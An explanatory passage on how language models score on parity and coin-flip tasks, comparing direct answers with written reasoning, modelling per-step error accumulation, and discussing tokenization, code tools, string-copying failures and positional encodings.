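A popular version of the test asks about coin flips. A coin starts heads up, several named people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. If three people flip the coin and a fourth doesn't, the question is the parity of 1110. *Chain of Draft* (2025) covers 250 such questions with four people each, and *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) includes a parity task. Scores are percentages, and guessing would get about 50:

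| Model | Task | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Four coin flips | 73.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four coin flips | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Parity | 49.6 | 76.5 |

The first two rows come from *Chain of Draft* and cover two models from 2024. Four flips allow only 16 patterns, so direct-answer accuracy well above chance shows little about longer strings. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, performed at chance without intermediate steps and was still wrong almost a quarter of the time with them.

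Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,550 characters per parity question on average, while a model of similar size in the same study, which had trained on the tasks, wrote about 1,700 and scored 98.3%. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), a benchmark of formal-language tasks not limited to parity, also found that some models with very long reasoning scored only moderately, often because they repeated the same failed steps. Accuracy in that benchmark fell sharply with longer inputs for every model tested.

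The reasoning can't be too short either, if the bound for hard attention is a good guide. Amiri and colleagues tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini on parity and found that the length of their reasoning grew at least in proportion to the length of the string.

The number of steps matters even when the model writes all of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested modest-sized open models on parity questions in everyday language, with 10 to 50 actions each. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped markedly as the number of actions grew. With 50 actions, 78.6% of its errors came from recalling the wrong name, meaning it lost its place in the list. Switching off certain attention heads at the positions where errors occurred raised its average accuracy over seven tasks, including this one, from 41.7% to 61.3%.

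Some loss with length is unavoidable if each step has a fixed chance of error. Suppose a step leaves the state wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two such errors cancel, so after n steps the answer is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2:

| Error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 90.9% | 68.4% |
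| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.2% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time does no better than a coin flip on 500-bit strings. A score near 50% on long strings can therefore come from a model that applies the right method but makes rare errors, so testers have to check the written steps to distinguish such a model from one that is guessing.

Related tests suggest that stronger models make fewer mistakes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well models follow a series of updates to a described situation. Almost all models were nearly perfect with no updates. With two updates, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the smaller Llama 3 did much worse, while GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 declined less, especially when they wrote out intermediate steps.

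### What else can affect a language model's score

Models asked for a direct answer sometimes write out reasoning anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tests 29 models and compares direct answers requested by the prompt with direct answers forced by the test. On one benchmark, the median gain from written steps was 50.0 points over requested answers and 58.9 points over forced ones. These benchmarks did not test parity, but the same problem could inflate parity scores reported as "without reasoning". The GPT-4o result on coin flips avoids this problem because its direct answers were one token long.

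Tokenization is another complication because language models read text in chunks that can contain several digits. If a model receives 101101 as two chunks of 101, it can add up the 1s only if it has learned how many each chunk contains. Spaces between the digits usually prevent this problem, and so does the coin-flip wording. The GPT-3 trials included strings with spaces, and the model still guessed, so chunking was not its only problem.

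A model with access to a code tool can also write a one-line program that counts the 1s and takes the remainder after division by two, instead of computing parity itself. The score then measures whether the model wrote that program and copied the string into it correctly, because a single wrong bit changes the answer.

Even copying a string can be unreliable. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, made up of only two distinct symbols. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy on longer ones was often well below 50%. In a separate test on strings of 1,000 symbols, accuracy fell as the strings came closer to exact repetition of a short block. The likely cause is that a model finds its place by searching for the last few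 symbols it wrote, which occur in many places in a repetitive string.

Ordinary random bits should be easier to copy than the study's deliberately repetitive strings, but they also contain repeats, since a given 8-bit pattern appears about four times in 1,000 random bits. Copying accuracy here, like every-step accuracy, counts a copy as correct only if every bit is right. If a model copies half of all 1,000-bit strings perfectly and its errors are independent flips, it gets about 0.07% of bits wrong, but its copies would still have the right parity only about 62% of the time.

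Changing the positional encoding largely fixes the errors small models make when copying long strings. The new encoding gives each token a row and a column, with a new row at each line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each symbol is a fixed number of columns away from its original, however long the string is. One-layer models trained with this encoding made no errors when copying strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. A parity scratchpad on its own line would have the same layout, with each result below its bit, but the experiments cover only copying.
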